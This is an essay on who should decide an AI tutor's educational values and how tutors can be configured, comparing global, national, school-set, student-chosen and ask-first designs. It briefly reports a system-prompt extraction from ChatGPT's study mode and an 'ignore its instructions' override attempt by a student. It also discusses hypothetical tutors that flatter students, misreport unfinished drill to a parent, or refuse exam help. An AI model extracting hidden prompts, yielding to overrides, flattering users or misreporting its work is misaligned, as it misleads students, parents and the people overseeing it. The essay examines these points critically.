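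*Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (2026) examined how models adapt mathematics word problems to other regions, for example by replacing names and foods. The models agreed on the type of change to make in 62.5% of cases, but on the exact replacement in only 33.5%. Since models differ this much even when adapting word problems, a school may learn very little about one model by testing another, which is one more reason to test several.

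A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could send the photosynthesis request to several current models in Chinese, Finnish and English, with and without naming a country, and repeat each version many times. Half of the requests could mention an exam in three weeks. People who didn't know which version had produced a reply could then sort the replies into lists, quizzes, questions and investigations. I expect mentioning the exam would change the replies more than naming a country would, but that is only a guess.

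Deciding which replies fit a country would be harder. In the World Values Survey, respondents choose which qualities children should learn at home from a list that includes hard work, imagination, independence, perseverance and obedience. None of the survey's other questions on values is closer to the dispute over drill and projects. A parent in Shanghai and a parent in Helsinki could both choose hard work and imagination and still disagree about how their children should spend an hour of biology. Researchers would therefore have to show parents, teachers and students the actual replies and ask which they would want.

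## Who may decide a tutor's educational values

If researchers showed parents, teachers and students the possible replies to the photosynthesis request, members of the same family would probably choose different ones. Somebody still has to decide how the tutor should respond. The student, the parents, the teacher, the state and the company that builds the tutor all have some claim to make that decision, but each claim depends on at least one doubtful premise.

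### The student

The case for the student goes like this:

1. People may decide matters that mainly affect their own lives, once they can understand the choice.
2. A 17-year-old can understand the choice between a list, a quiz and an investigation.
3. How the tutor helps mainly affects the student.
4. So the student should decide how the tutor helps.

International law partly supports this argument. The United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989) treats most people under 18 as children and requires states to give a child's views "due weight" according to age and maturity. It also protects a child's freedom to seek information of all kinds. Most countries have ratified it, but the United States has not, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights*. However, the Convention binds governments, not companies, and requiring due weight for children's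 views does not give them a right to decide.

It is also unclear what obeying the student means. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), distinguishes several things an AI system could follow. A tutor that follows instructions sends the twenty facts. One that follows the student's intention, which is to pass the exam, might give a quiz instead. A tutor could also act on the preferences the student's behavior reveals, on what the student would want if rational and well informed, or on what is objectively good for the student. A company that promises to let students decide still has to choose among these.

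Gabriel adds that preferences adapt to circumstances, so people with few opportunities may learn to want little. A student who has done nothing but past papers since age twelve may not ask for an investigation, having never enjoyed one.

A student's choice of a tutor's educational values also affects the adult that student will become, who has no say yet. The premise that the choice mainly affects the student making it is therefore the most open to challenge.

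### The open-future argument

The philosopher Joel Feinberg made this point in 1980 in an essay on what he called the child's right to an open future. Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, sets out the argument and criticizes it. Feinberg thought adults hold some rights "in trust" for children who cannot use them yet. A two-month-old baby can't walk down a sidewalk, but anyone who cut off the baby's legs would violate its future right to do so. Education should likewise send children into adult life "with as many open opportunities as possible". *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) points out that the trustee may have to protect these opportunities partly against the child.

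Both sides of the dispute over drill can use this argument, since high marks keep careers in medicine and engineering open, while practice at finding questions does the same for research and perhaps some kinds of business. Students have limited time in an evening, so a tutor can't keep every option open.

Millum thinks adults' right to choose for themselves doesn't imply that nobody may choose for them as children, because respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide now. For example, if someone lends you a pen today, it doesn't matter that they would refuse tomorrow.

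If children had a right to the most open future possible, ordinary decisions would also violate it. In one example from Millum's *No right to an open future*, a mother takes a good job in another city, where her son's new school is adequate but has no music lessons and teaches one language fewer. He loses some options, but it is hard to believe that she has violated his rights. A right to a reasonable range of options is more plausible, but it doesn't specify which options matter, so someone has to decide. Millum concludes that children's interests and their less controversial rights can support whatever is sound in claims about an open future.

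Few philosophers would deny, though, that children should be able to develop the capacity to make their own choices. This limits what a tutor should do over many years. Giving a student one list of facts doesn't harm that capacity, but answering every question from age 7 to age 17 might leave an adult who can't work through a problem or judge an argument alone. That risk is a reason for a tutor to watch for long-term dependence, but not to refuse to help a student whose exam is three weeks away.

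### Parents

Parents can argue from what children lack:

1. Children cannot yet judge long-term consequences well, so someone has to lend them judgment.
2. Parents usually know their child best and care about the child most.
3. Whoever is best placed to lend judgment should decide how the child studies.
4. So parents should decide how the tutor helps.

The idea of lending comes from *Special Agents*, which describes a child as borrowing a parent's capacities. Parents also have interests of their own. *Educational goods and values*, by Brighouse, Ladd and colleagues, mentions their interest in raising a child in a particular faith and in doing their best for the child by their own judgment.

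Article 13 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966) protects two parental liberties. Parents may choose a school outside the public system, provided it meets minimum standards, and they may ensure that their children's religious and moral education fits their own convictions. A parent could reasonably cite the article against a tutor that argued with the family's religion. The article does not cover teaching methods, so it gives parents no right to choose, for example, whether a child learns photosynthesis through drill or experiment.

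The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General Comment No. 13, The right to education* (1999) states that teaching methods must be acceptable to students and, "in appropriate cases, parents".

The premise that parents know best is weaker when families are competing. Poorer Korean families cut their spending on tutoring when richer ones did, which suggests that some of the demand comes from watching other families rather than from knowing one's own child. Parents' authority is also temporary, because a child who can judge the consequences of a choice no longer needs to rely on someone else's judgment. *The Rights and Duties of Childrearing* (2003) goes further and argues that parents have significantly fewer rights over their children than people generally think.

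### Teachers

A teacher's claim rests on knowing the student's work:

1. The right help depends on what a student already knows and what the class will do next.
2. The teacher usually knows this better than the parents, the ministry or the company.
3. The person who knows which help would work should choose it.
4. So the teacher should set the tutor.

Suppose the Finnish student's teacher left the project question open because the point of the exercise was to find one. A tutor that offers five good questions defeats that purpose, and only the teacher could have prevented it.

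But a teacher can know which help would work without knowing what goal it should serve. Teacher training doesn't show whether exam marks or a lasting interest in biology matters more in a particular student's life. Teachers also face pressures of their own, especially where officials judge schools by how many students they send to university. Their claim to decide the tutor's values is therefore strong for work they have set and much weaker for what a student does at home in their own time.

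### The state

The best-known argument for public authority over education is in Amy Gutmann's *Democratic Education* (1987). Gutmann doesn't give the state sole control. Parents, citizens and professional educators share authority, and citizens settle many of their disagreements by democratic deliberation. Applied to tutors, the argument would be:

1. How children learn shapes a society that everyone has to share.
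2. Citizens reasonably disagree about how children should learn.
3. On a shared matter of this kind, a democratic decision has more authority than one person's conviction.
4. So a democratic state may set aims for tutors.

The review *Republican Citizenship* (1988) explains two limits that Gutmann puts on this authority. Under "nonrepression", a state may not stifle children's critical faculties. Under "nondiscrimination", it may not exclude some children from an education adequate for citizenship. A ministry could therefore ask for more practice in arithmetic. It could not order a tutor to avoid criticism of the government, or reserve open questions for elite schools and give all other students drills.

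The premise about democratic decisions doesn't apply to every state. China has no competitive national elections, so Gutmann's argument does little to justify the education ministry's authority to decide a tutor's values. The ministry would need a different argument, for example that only a government can coordinate millions of competing families.

Brighouse, in *Civic Education and Liberal Legitimacy*, finds it puzzling that a liberal state regulates education, because such a state is legitimate only if its citizens freely endorse it. Even a democratic government that set the values of every child's tutor would be shaping the voters who later judge it. Textbooks already raise this worry, but tutors raise it more strongly because they can talk with each child every evening.

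### The company

A company can appeal to the freedom to run different kinds of schools:

1. Anyone may offer a distinctive kind of education that meets minimum standards.
2. Families who dislike it can go elsewhere.
3. So a company may build its own view of education into its tutor, much as a Montessori school lets children choose their own activities.

Article 13 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights protects the freedom to establish and direct educational institutions. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights confirms that this freedom extends to legal entities, which would include companies, but it is uncertain whether an AI tutor counts as an "educational institution". The committee also holds that the Covenant's aims apply to all education, including private and informal teaching, so a company could hardly claim the freedom and ignore the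 aims.

Switching tutors is much harder than the argument implies. Parents can visit a Montessori school and see what it does, but students often can't see a tutor's system prompt. Their school may have picked the tutor for them, and a rival product may run on the same language model. A default in a popular chatbot also affects many millions of children, far more than the few hundred affected by one school's philosophy.

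Brighouse and colleagues discuss officials who could move money to poorer schools by a method too opaque for voters to understand. The officials might hold back out of respect for democracy, even if the result would be fairer. A company is in much the same position if it is sure that asking students questions is better than giving them answers, and puts this into a prompt that nobody outside the company can read. Because the company has to choose some default, it is responsible for choosing carefully and explaining the choice, but it doesn't gain the right to overrule everyone else.

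### Looking for a fair procedure

None of these arguments gives one party authority over everything a tutor does. Gabriel makes a similar point about AI in general. People hold many reasonable views about what is right, so even if a developer has found the true one, others have no particular reason to accept the developer's word. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people with different beliefs could endorse as fair. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) argues that without such principles, some people would impose their views on others.

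One way to look for such principles is the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", in which people choose rules without knowing what position they will occupy. If you chose the rules for AI tutors this way, you might turn out to be an exam candidate whose family can't afford coaching, a ten-year-old with endless questions about frogs, or that child's worried father. You would probably reject a tutor that refuses to drill, since you might be the candidate, and a tutor that only drills, since you might be the ten-year-old. You would also want to know who had configured the tutor and how to object. The exercise is better at ruling out unacceptable tutors than at settling a disagreement between the father and the child.

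Another way is to find principles that people already share, even if they hold them for different reasons. In education, treaties come closest to providing these. Article 29 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child directs education toward developing children's abilities "to their fullest potential" and preparing them for responsible life in a free society. It also calls for respect for parents, for the child's own culture, for national values and for other civilizations. A tutor that belittled a family's belief in memorization would go against this. But governments could agree on these aims partly because they are so general. Both disciplined practice and open-ended exploration, for example, can develop a child's potential.

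The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child warns in *General Comment No. 1, The Aims of Education* (2001) that teaching which focuses primarily on accumulating knowledge, prompts competition and overburdens children may seriously hamper their development. GlobalChild, a website on children's rights, notes that states have also faced criticism for prioritizing rote learning.

The warning concerns teaching that is mostly of this kind, so it does not condemn all exam-driven schooling. A few weeks of spaced quizzes need not fall under it. The same comment says that no child should leave school unequipped for the challenges they can expect, and for many Chinese students the entrance exam is one of these. General comments interpret a treaty and have less legal force than the treaty itself.

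Choosing who takes part in a fair procedure reopens the argument over whose values a tutor should carry. Most of the students who use these tutors are too young to vote, so an ordinary democratic process would leave out the people it affects most.

### Matching the majority in the user's country

A simpler proposal is that a tutor should follow the values most people hold in the user's country. This would stop a handful of companies from spreading their own view of education everywhere. The proposal would face three difficulties even if researchers used better survey measures than they have so far.

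A majority can be wrong about education. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model's output with the World Values Survey, but it uses the survey to describe what people believe, without implying that they are right. If most parents in a country approved of hitting pupils for wrong answers, a tutor still shouldn't recommend it. Many people also think that rereading is a good way to study, but this is a mistake about memory, however many people believe it.

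Majority opinion about educational aims deserves weight, but a survey shouldn't be treated as a vote. The respondents had no chance to debate the matter, and nobody told them that their answers would decide how a neighbor's child studies.

The proposal also serves minorities badly. Suppose 60% of families want mostly drill and 40% want mostly projects. A tutor that always follows the majority suits 60% of families. A tutor that imitates the national mix, giving drill to a random 60% of students and projects to the rest, suits only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Asking each family works better than relying on national averages. A tutor that asks, and understands the answer nine times out of ten, suits 90% of families.

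Some of these families have moved between countries. Under Article 29, children should learn to respect the national values of both the country where they live and the country they may come from. A girl with Chinese parents in Helsinki therefore has two sets of values to respect, and the article doesn't rank them. Gutmann (2010), in *Educating for Individual Freedom and Democratic Citizenship*, argues that individuals are more than the sum of their cultural identities and objects to education that treats children as mere means of passing on a culture.

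Finally, educational values can conflict within one country. China's government has told schools to drill less, many parents pay for more drill, and admission still depends on entrance exams. A developer could build a different tutor around each of these and describe all three as Chinese. Knowing the country is most useful for practical facts, such as the syllabus and exam dates.

### One evidence-based method for everyone

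The opposite proposal is to ignore national values and give every student whatever research shows to work. Memory probably does work in much the same way in Shanghai and Helsinki, but the usual recommendations combine a finding about learning with a decision about aims.

| Recommendation | What research can show | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz students instead of letting them reread | Recall usually leaves more in memory a week later | Whether this material is worth remembering |
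| Explain first to beginners | Beginners often score higher when they get an explanation first | Whether a higher score is worth less practice at finding things out |
| Let teenagers try a problem before teaching the method | They often understand the concept better | Whether the concept matters more than covering another topic |
| Don't give away answers | Students who get answers can do worse when working alone | Which things people should be able to do without AI |

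The middle column should be the same for everybody, at least until trials show that students in different places respond differently. The last column can vary between students in the same classroom.

More research wouldn't fill in that last column. Brighouse and colleagues imagine officials who are confident that frequent, rigorous testing is the best way to raise children's performance and would do no lasting psychological harm. They might still reject it because it would make school miserable for some children. Childhood is part of a person's life, so a bad year at age nine is a loss even if it does the adult no harm.

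Brighouse, Ladd and colleagues propose a more careful way of combining evidence with values. They name six capacities that education should develop: economic productivity, personal autonomy, democratic competence, healthy relationships, treating others as moral equals, and personal fulfillment. *Educational Goods* (Brighouse, Ladd and colleagues, 2020), a summary of their later book, advises policymakers to identify the values at stake, work out which decisions affect them, use evidence to compare the options, and then choose the best overall. They want policy to be "data-informed but values-driven".

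Brighouse, Ladd, Loeb and Swift's list of educational values would help a developer notice that exam drill mostly serves economic productivity, while a project may do more for autonomy or fulfillment. They say they offer no guidance on weighing these values against each other, and they warn that their list reflects values common in Western countries and may not apply everywhere. Lindblom (2018), in *Goods, Principles, and Values in the Brighouse, Ladd, Loeb and Swift Framework*, would base the framework on an overlapping consensus instead of human flourishing, which again requires finding principles that people already share.

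The proposal is still right that a tutor should tell students in China and Finland the same thing about how memory works.

### A parent who wants drill and a child who wants projects

Suppose a father pays for an AI tutor and sets it to forty minutes of exam drill every evening. His daughter tells the tutor she would rather find out why her pondweed has stopped bubbling.

Under the United Nations Convention, parents have the main responsibility for bringing up a child, but their guidance must be consistent with the child's "evolving capacities". The Convention gives no ages for a dispute about homework, so the table is only a rough suggestion.

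| Daughter's age | Who should normally decide | What the tutor could do |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | The father, within limits | Keep the drill short, then help with the pondweed |
| 12 | The father decides how much drill, the daughter decides much of the rest | Use the pondweed to practice required material where it fits |
| 15 | Both, with her view counting heavily | Tell each of them what the other choice would probably cost |
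| 17 | The daughter | Follow her plan, and mention the exam if she seems to have forgotten it |

An eight-year-old can't judge what she will need for an exam at fifteen, so her father has to. But he has this authority for her sake. Brighouse and colleagues list purposeless play and naive curiosity among the good things that may be available only in childhood. A few extra marks years later may not be worth losing that play and curiosity every evening.

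The question is hardest at fifteen, particularly in China, where students take the senior high entrance exam at about that age. The stakes give a father a reason to insist that his daughter think again, but it is her life that the exam will affect. The US Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), when it allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after eighth grade. Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part, because the Court had not heard from most of the children.

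The daughter is owed honesty even before she can make all her own decisions. Millum argues that a child who can partly think for herself deserves some respect for her choices now, and that this is a reason not to manipulate her. The tutor therefore shouldn't satisfy the father by disguising drill as a project. It also shouldn't tell him that she has finished the drill when she hasn't.

The table should stay the same if the preferences were reversed, with the father wanting projects and the daughter wanting drill. Anyone who would then give the father more power when she is 17, or the daughter more when she is 8, is probably defending projects rather than a view about who should decide.

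### A state that wants creativity while its exam rewards recall

Suppose an education ministry requires AI tutors to favor open-ended projects, but university places still depend on an exam that mostly tests recall. If a 17-year-old asks for drill, the tutor will have to either undermine the policy or let the student lose marks.

The policy has some authority if it came from a democratic decision. But the state also chose the exam, and the exam determines where the student goes next. Only the state can end the conflict by changing the exam. In the last year or so before the exam, the student therefore has the better claim to decide.

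The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child calls it "clearly inadequate" to superimpose new aims on an existing school system without deeper changes. The committee was discussing curricula, textbooks and school policies, but its criticism would also apply to making a creativity-focused tutor compulsory while leaving the exam unchanged. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights says that states must not let the freedom to run private education lead to extreme disparities of opportunity. A ministry could itself create such disparities by removing exam help from the cheapest tutors.

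The ministry's case is much stronger for a ten-year-old whose exam is years away. The tutor could give most of its time to questions and investigations, as long as the child also learns the facts that later work depends on. It could tell even the 17-year-old that designing an experiment is an official aim of the course, although the exam gives few marks for it, and let the student decide whether to spend a Saturday on one.

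## Ways of setting a tutor's values in practice

A ministry that wants creativity, a father who wants drill and a student who wants time for other things can influence an AI tutor only through its settings. Five designs cover most of the possibilities. A company can set one default for the whole world, or a government or company can set one for each country. A school or teacher can choose the settings, or the student can choose them freely. The tutor can also ask what the student is trying to do before it helps.

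### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a language model can be pluralistic, meaning able to represent different values and perspectives. Each would produce a different kind of study advice.

In Overton pluralism, the model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. If W(x) is the set of reasonable answers to question x, the model's output should be the whole set:

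M(x) = W(x)

If asked how to spend the last three weeks before an exam, such a tutor would describe daily quizzes, past papers and extra work on weak topics, and explain what each is good for.

Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a large part of the population agrees with it. The second criterion is a problem for study advice because many students believe rereading works. A tutor that applied the definition literally would present rereading as a reasonable alternative to recall. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge the risk of false balance and suggest that a model could state how much support each answer has.

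Steerable pluralism means that a model can faithfully reflect a particular attribute, such as a value or a culture, when someone specifies it. A biology teacher might instruct an AI tutor that "students recall first and look things up afterward", and the tutor should then apply that principle to its advice on photosynthesis, genetics and frogs. If the attribute is as broad as "Chinese", the model may stereotype a varied group of people.

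*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes both cultural adaptation and personalization as steering. A company therefore uses much the same technique to adapt a tutor to a country's supposed values as to a student's own wishes. The ethical difference lies in who chose the attribute the tutor adapts to and how much that attribute reveals about the student.

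In distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as some population would:

P(model gives y | x) = share of population G that would give y

If half of a country's teachers would answer the photosynthesis request with a quiz, 30% with an explanation and 20% with an experiment, the tutor would choose among the three at random in those proportions. This is useful for simulating a survey but a poor way to help a student, who might be told to drill one day and explore the next. Somebody also has to choose the population, and the tutor would behave differently if it were matched to parents instead of teachers.

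Sorensen and colleagues argue that ordinary training makes this third form harder to achieve, because developers fit models to an average of people's preferences and treat disagreement as noise. This problem matters less for a tutor than for a pollster, because a tutor mostly needs to be steerable. The five designs differ in who steers the tutor.

### One default for everyone

With a global default, the company uses training and a standard system prompt to set how the tutor should behave. The model receives the same instructions for a student in Shandong as for one in Helsinki. Each student sees an ordinary chat window, with little to show that anyone has made a choice about teaching.

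OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Fixed "root" rules come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level instructions, those of the developer who builds a product, those of the user, and finally guidelines, which apply only when nothing above conflicts with them. Even a hint in the conversation can override a guideline. If a guideline determines what kind of study help the tutor gives, a student who mentions an exam in three weeks could get a different reply without changing any setting.

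OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a default as the model's "best guess" when nobody has specified a preference. It also says that a more intelligent model would still need such guesses: "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make". This matches the distinction between what makes people learn and what learning is for. OpenAI's staff make the tradeoffs, since any employee can propose a change and a group drawn from across the company approves it. Outsiders, such as a teacher in Gansu, can send feedback but have no vote.

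OpenAI has moved the default for teenagers toward guidance. It added principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025 (OpenAI, *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025) and revised them on August 18, 2026 (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). The same day, it launched a separate version of its chatbot for teens. It automatically places users in this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). When a teen seems to be taking a shortcut on an assignment, a reminder can redirect them to Study Mode, OpenAI's guided mode.

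"AI should support learning, not shortcut it," OpenAI writes. The trials in Turkey and the records from central China partly support this as a rule about homework. But software without access to the exam timetable may treat a request for twenty facts to memorize as a shortcut. A global default fails in this way for every student whose situation its designers didn't consider, which can be many students if the chatbot is popular.

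Even a global default contains local assumptions. On the day ChatGPT's study mode launched, the programmer Simon Willison got ChatGPT to reveal what appeared to be the mode's system prompt. Willison (2025) thought it was genuine because several attempts produced the same text. If a student doesn't give a level, the prompt tells the model to pitch explanations to "a 10th grade student", an American label for students of about 15 or 16. Both of our 17-year-olds would at first get explanations a little too simple for them, unless they mentioned their age.

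### A default for each country

A ministry or company builds a national default by writing a description of the country's schools, including the syllabus, the exams and perhaps the preferred style of teaching. The product works out the student's country from the account, location or language, and adds the description to the system prompt. Students see that the tutor is set up for their local exams, but they may not notice that it also has a built-in assumption about how they should learn.

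The factual half of this is useful, and Google has built something close to it. Its Gemini chatbot offers free, full-length practice tests for the SAT, an American college admission test, and for two Indian entrance exams, JEE Main for engineering and NEET UG for medicine. Educational companies supply the material, including The Princeton Review for the SAT (Google, *Keep your SAT prep on track with practice tests in Gemini*, 2026) and Physics Wallah and Careers360 for NEET UG (Google, *Prepare for the NEET UG with practice tests in Gemini*, 2026). Students start a test by asking for it, so Google doesn't have to assume that everyone in India wants exam practice.

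Gemini's practice tests still favor some students. NDTV reports that the JEE tests came in several languages, but the NEET tests were available only in English when they launched in April 2026. Candidates can sit the real NEET in Hindi, Tamil and other Indian languages. Google told reporters that India leads the world in daily use of Gemini for learning, so the company has a commercial reason to help with Indian exams, whatever its view of exam-driven schooling.

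The values part of a national default is much riskier, because students in the same country need different things. Developers also can't rely on models to infer a country's educational values from its name, since Tao and colleagues found that naming a country did little to make models answer like that country's teachers. A company that only told a model "this student is Finnish" might therefore get a stereotype of Finland or no change.

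The other danger is political control, because whoever writes the description can also ban topics. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services for the public to uphold "core socialist values". A tutor under those rules might teach photosynthesis very well but be of no use to a history student who wants to question an official account.

OpenAI's Model Spec promises that adapting ChatGPT to a country will never override rules above the guideline level, such as the one on objectivity. It makes an exception for legal compliance, so a government could still require changes by passing a law. OpenAI encourages but does not require outside developers to follow the same principle. A ministry that built its own tutor on an OpenAI model would therefore have more freedom than OpenAI allows itself in ChatGPT.

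### What governments have done

China's government promotes AI in schools but limits how young children use it. Xinhua's *China's AI classroom revolution takes root* (2026) reports that the Education Ministry launched an "AI Plus Education" action plan in April 2026 to expand AI in classrooms and encourage teaching across subjects. Wang Jiayi, a vice minister, describes a future in which learners have individual learning paths and more autonomy. This is further evidence that drill is not China's official preference.

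Ministry guidelines from May 2025 bar primary students from using open-ended AI text generation on their own. Xinhua's *Chinese schools embrace AI tools, with caveats* (2026) opens with a primary school sixth grader in Shenyang who uses the chatbot Doubao to check her mathematics. Whether this breaks the guidelines presumably depends on whether an adult is with her. Her school encourages students to treat AI as a learning assistant rather than an answer machine, and OpenAI encourages American teenagers to do much the same.

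In China, the state has set a direction, but teachers keep much of the control in practice. At Beijing No. 13 Secondary School, an AI system uses students' homework and quiz results to generate questions at different levels, and teachers revise the questions before using them, so they still decide what each class gets.

In March 2025 South Korea introduced AI digital textbooks for mathematics, English and computing as official textbooks. They adjusted exercises to each student's results. Many teachers and parents had objected to the extra screen time and the speed of the change. In August 2025 the National Assembly removed the books' official status but let schools keep using them as supplementary material. Democratic control of education should allow an elected body to correct a ministry, and here it did so within six months, but schools had to change plans in the middle of a school year.

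Estonia's AI Leap program, a partnership between the state and private companies, started in September 2025 with students in grades 10 and 11. It gives students and teachers access to AI tools and trains the teachers. Singapore has built AI tools into the Student Learning Space, the online platform its schools share. Teachers can assign these tools, for instance to give feedback on short written answers. Both national programs leave teachers much of the choice about how to teach.

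India's central government has put more emphasis on teaching children about AI, and planned to start in grade 3 from the 2026–27 school year. Its National Education Policy of 2020 calls for board exams to test core understanding rather than months of memorization. An American company already offers mock entrance exams to any Indian student with a Google account. If the government wants AI tutors to serve its educational aims, it will have to do more than teach children about AI.

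### Settings chosen by a school or teacher

Under this design, an administrator decides which tools students can open, and a teacher can add instructions for a class or a single task. The model receives these instructions before the student's message and gives them priority over it. The student sees how the tutor behaves but often can't read the instructions.

An example that OpenAI published with its first Model Spec in 2024 shows how this should work. A developer has told the model to tutor a ninth grader in mathematics and give only hints. The problem is to find the dimensions of a rectangular garden that is 3 meters longer than it is wide and has an area of 40 square meters. The student tells the model to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. Because the developer's instructions outrank the user's, the model should help the student reach an equation such as w(w + 3) = 40, without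 revealing that the garden is 5 meters by 8.

OpenAI gives developers this much power partly because it expects those who restrict users too heavily to lose out to competitors. This reasoning is weaker for schools, since students rarely choose their school's tutor. But students can open a different chatbot at home, so a strict school tutor may do little more than move the copying to another app.

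Google's recent changes show how coarse a school's choice can be. *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the company opened Gemini to school students of all ages in August. In November, *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026) announced that Google's Guided Learning mode was coming to Search and to Google Classroom, where teachers set and collect work. It also promised new controls for schools.

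Rojas (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide* that Guided Learning began reaching Classroom in schools that had already enabled Gemini, and that a pilot in Search was due to start in some American schools later that month. Google will also keep its AI products off for school students until administrators turn them on, a change expected in early 2027. Schools that refuse the AI tools will also lose Google Search on those accounts. An administrator who only wants students to practice without a chatbot may therefore accept the AI tools to keep Search.

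An on–off switch also can't convey the distinctions a good teacher makes. The Finnish teacher needs a written instruction to let the tutor explain photosynthesis but stop it from suggesting a research question. Tao and colleagues propose testing whether models respond better to details such as a school's equipment and teaching approach than to a country's name. Teachers could easily supply such details, but nobody yet knows how much the details would help.

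The design can fail even when the tutor follows its instructions. A teacher may give thirty students the same setting when five of them need something else. A school that officials judge by its exam results may choose drill to protect its reputation. Students can't complain about the setting if it is hidden from them.

### Free choice by the student

The company builds several modes, the student picks one from a button or menu, and the model receives the instructions for that mode. ChatGPT has Study Mode, Gemini has Guided Learning and Claude has Learning Mode. According to BGR's *ChatGPT's Study Mode Only Works If You Stop Cheating*, Claude's mode also guides students to an answer without doing the work for them. OpenAI says it designed Study Mode with college students in mind, and it has since made the mode a central part of its product for 13-year-olds.

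Students want different things from an AI tutor. *Co-Designing LLM Tutors for Student Success* (Rai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how students in an introductory programming course at Georgia State University tried two of them. Khan Academy's Khanmigo mostly asked open questions such as "Why might it not be printing anything?", while Harvard's CS50.ai pointed to the line containing the error. Beginners found Khanmigo's steps helpful, but students short of time sometimes found them too slow. Confident programmers liked CS50.ai's directness, which could overwhelm beginners.

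Rai and colleagues recommend letting students switch between questions and direct feedback, with separate modes for deep review and quick checks before a quiz. They would still limit students' control by having tutors reveal hints gradually and show a full solution only after several attempts. The article reports what students liked, based on focus groups and chat logs, but doesn't compare how much they learned.

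The obvious problem with an optional study mode is that students opt out of effort. A student who sincerely wants to learn at four in the afternoon may, by eleven at night, want only to be finished, and she can turn the mode off just as easily at either time. OpenAI's Study Hours partly address this by letting teens or their parents choose times when Study Mode is on by default. When a student sets the hours herself, they help her keep her own commitment, which respects her judgment more than a reminder triggered by suspected cheating.

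Setting the hours doesn't give a parent full control over the tutoring, because OpenAI decides which options are available. A father who wants forty minutes of exam drill can schedule guided help, but Study Mode may use the time for questions and explanations instead.

### A tutor that asks first

In the last design, a company or school instructs the tutor to ask what the student is working toward before helping, if the student's message doesn't make it clear. The student answers a short question, and the model uses the answer for the rest of the conversation. In the terms of Sorensen and colleagues, a tutor that asks "a list, a quiz or an explanation?" briefly presents several reasonable options and then lets the student steer.

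The study-mode prompt that Willison extracted did some of this. It told the model to ask about goals and grade level "before diving in", and to keep the question light. But it also forbade, in capital letters, doing the user's work. A student's answer could therefore change the level and the activities, but could not get the tutor to provide a finished solution. A tutor can ask about goals even when most of the important choices have already been made for it.

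Students can lie. If saying "this isn't homework" produces the answer, other students at the school will quickly learn to say it. Frequent questions would also become tiresome, so a tutor should remember students' replies, which means storing information about teenagers.

Flattery is a subtler problem. Suppose a student says, "I'm a creative person, memorizing isn't for me." A tutor trained to please might praise her originality and drop the quizzes, though her memory works much like everyone else's. If another student says, "I'm Chinese, so I'm good at learning by heart," the tutor might assign more memorization. In both cases, it would do better to ask about the task, the deadline and what the student has already tried. The answers affect which help will work and give the tutor less to flatter.

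### The photosynthesis request under each design

The table is a thought experiment in which both students send their original request for the twenty photosynthesis facts. It assumes that the global default is a guided mode and that the national defaults follow the usual descriptions of China and Finland. The companies' chatbots may respond differently. ChatGPT and Gemini aren't officially available in mainland China, so the candidate there would probably use a Chinese product such as Doubao.

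| Design | Candidate in China | Project student in Finland |
|---|---|---|
| Global default | Asks where a tree's mass comes from | Asks the same question |
| National default | Quizzes the student on facts from the syllabus | Suggests an experiment with pondweed |
| School or teacher setting | Gives the facts once, then exam problems, because the teacher knows the class has memorized them | Explains the facts but leaves the research question to the student |
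| Student's choice | Sends the list | Sends the list |
| Asking first | Learns of the exam and checks which facts the student knows, then plans quizzes or harder problems | Learns of the project and gives a short overview, then asks what the student finds puzzling |

Under the global default, the tutor treats the students equally but ignores what they asked for. Its question could help the project student, who has time to think about it, but the candidate may answer it correctly without learning which other facts to revise.

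The national default is the easiest to get wrong, although it looks the most attentive to culture. If the student in China had a project and the student in Finland had the matriculation exam next month, both replies would be worse than useless. A tutor that asks first would still work, because it would get different answers.

Only letting the student choose produces the list right away for both. This works well for a student who will practice recalling the facts, but one who plans only to reread them would get no warning unless the company had written a suggestion into answer mode.

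Teachers can produce the best reply when they know the student and have written good instructions, as they have in the table. A teacher with 200 students might keep the standard setting, and then the third row would be the same as the first.

Asking first works well here partly because the request is so ambiguous. If the candidate had written, "My exam is in three weeks, I've never learned these, quiz me every other day," another question would waste a message.

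### Whom each design serves

Free choice best respects a 17-year-old's right to decide, but asking first better serves the student's goals. For an eight-year-old, either could leave the child with a decision they aren't ready to make. A guided default probably does the most for the adult the child will become, as long as it still gives the help the child needs now.

Teachers benefit most from settings they can write themselves, especially for work they assign. A national default suits the state. The state's claim to set one is strongest when the default covers the syllabus and minimum standards, and weakest when it also prescribes how students should study at home. A global default mainly benefits the company, which has to build and test only one tutor, but it can also protect students in countries whose governments would prefer a more obedient tutor.

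None of the five designs gives parents much control. A setting chosen by the school bypasses parents, while free choice and asking first both leave the decision to the child. OpenAI's linked accounts give parents a small power by letting them schedule study hours. A parent who objects to the teaching method itself can usually only take away the device or ask the school for a change.

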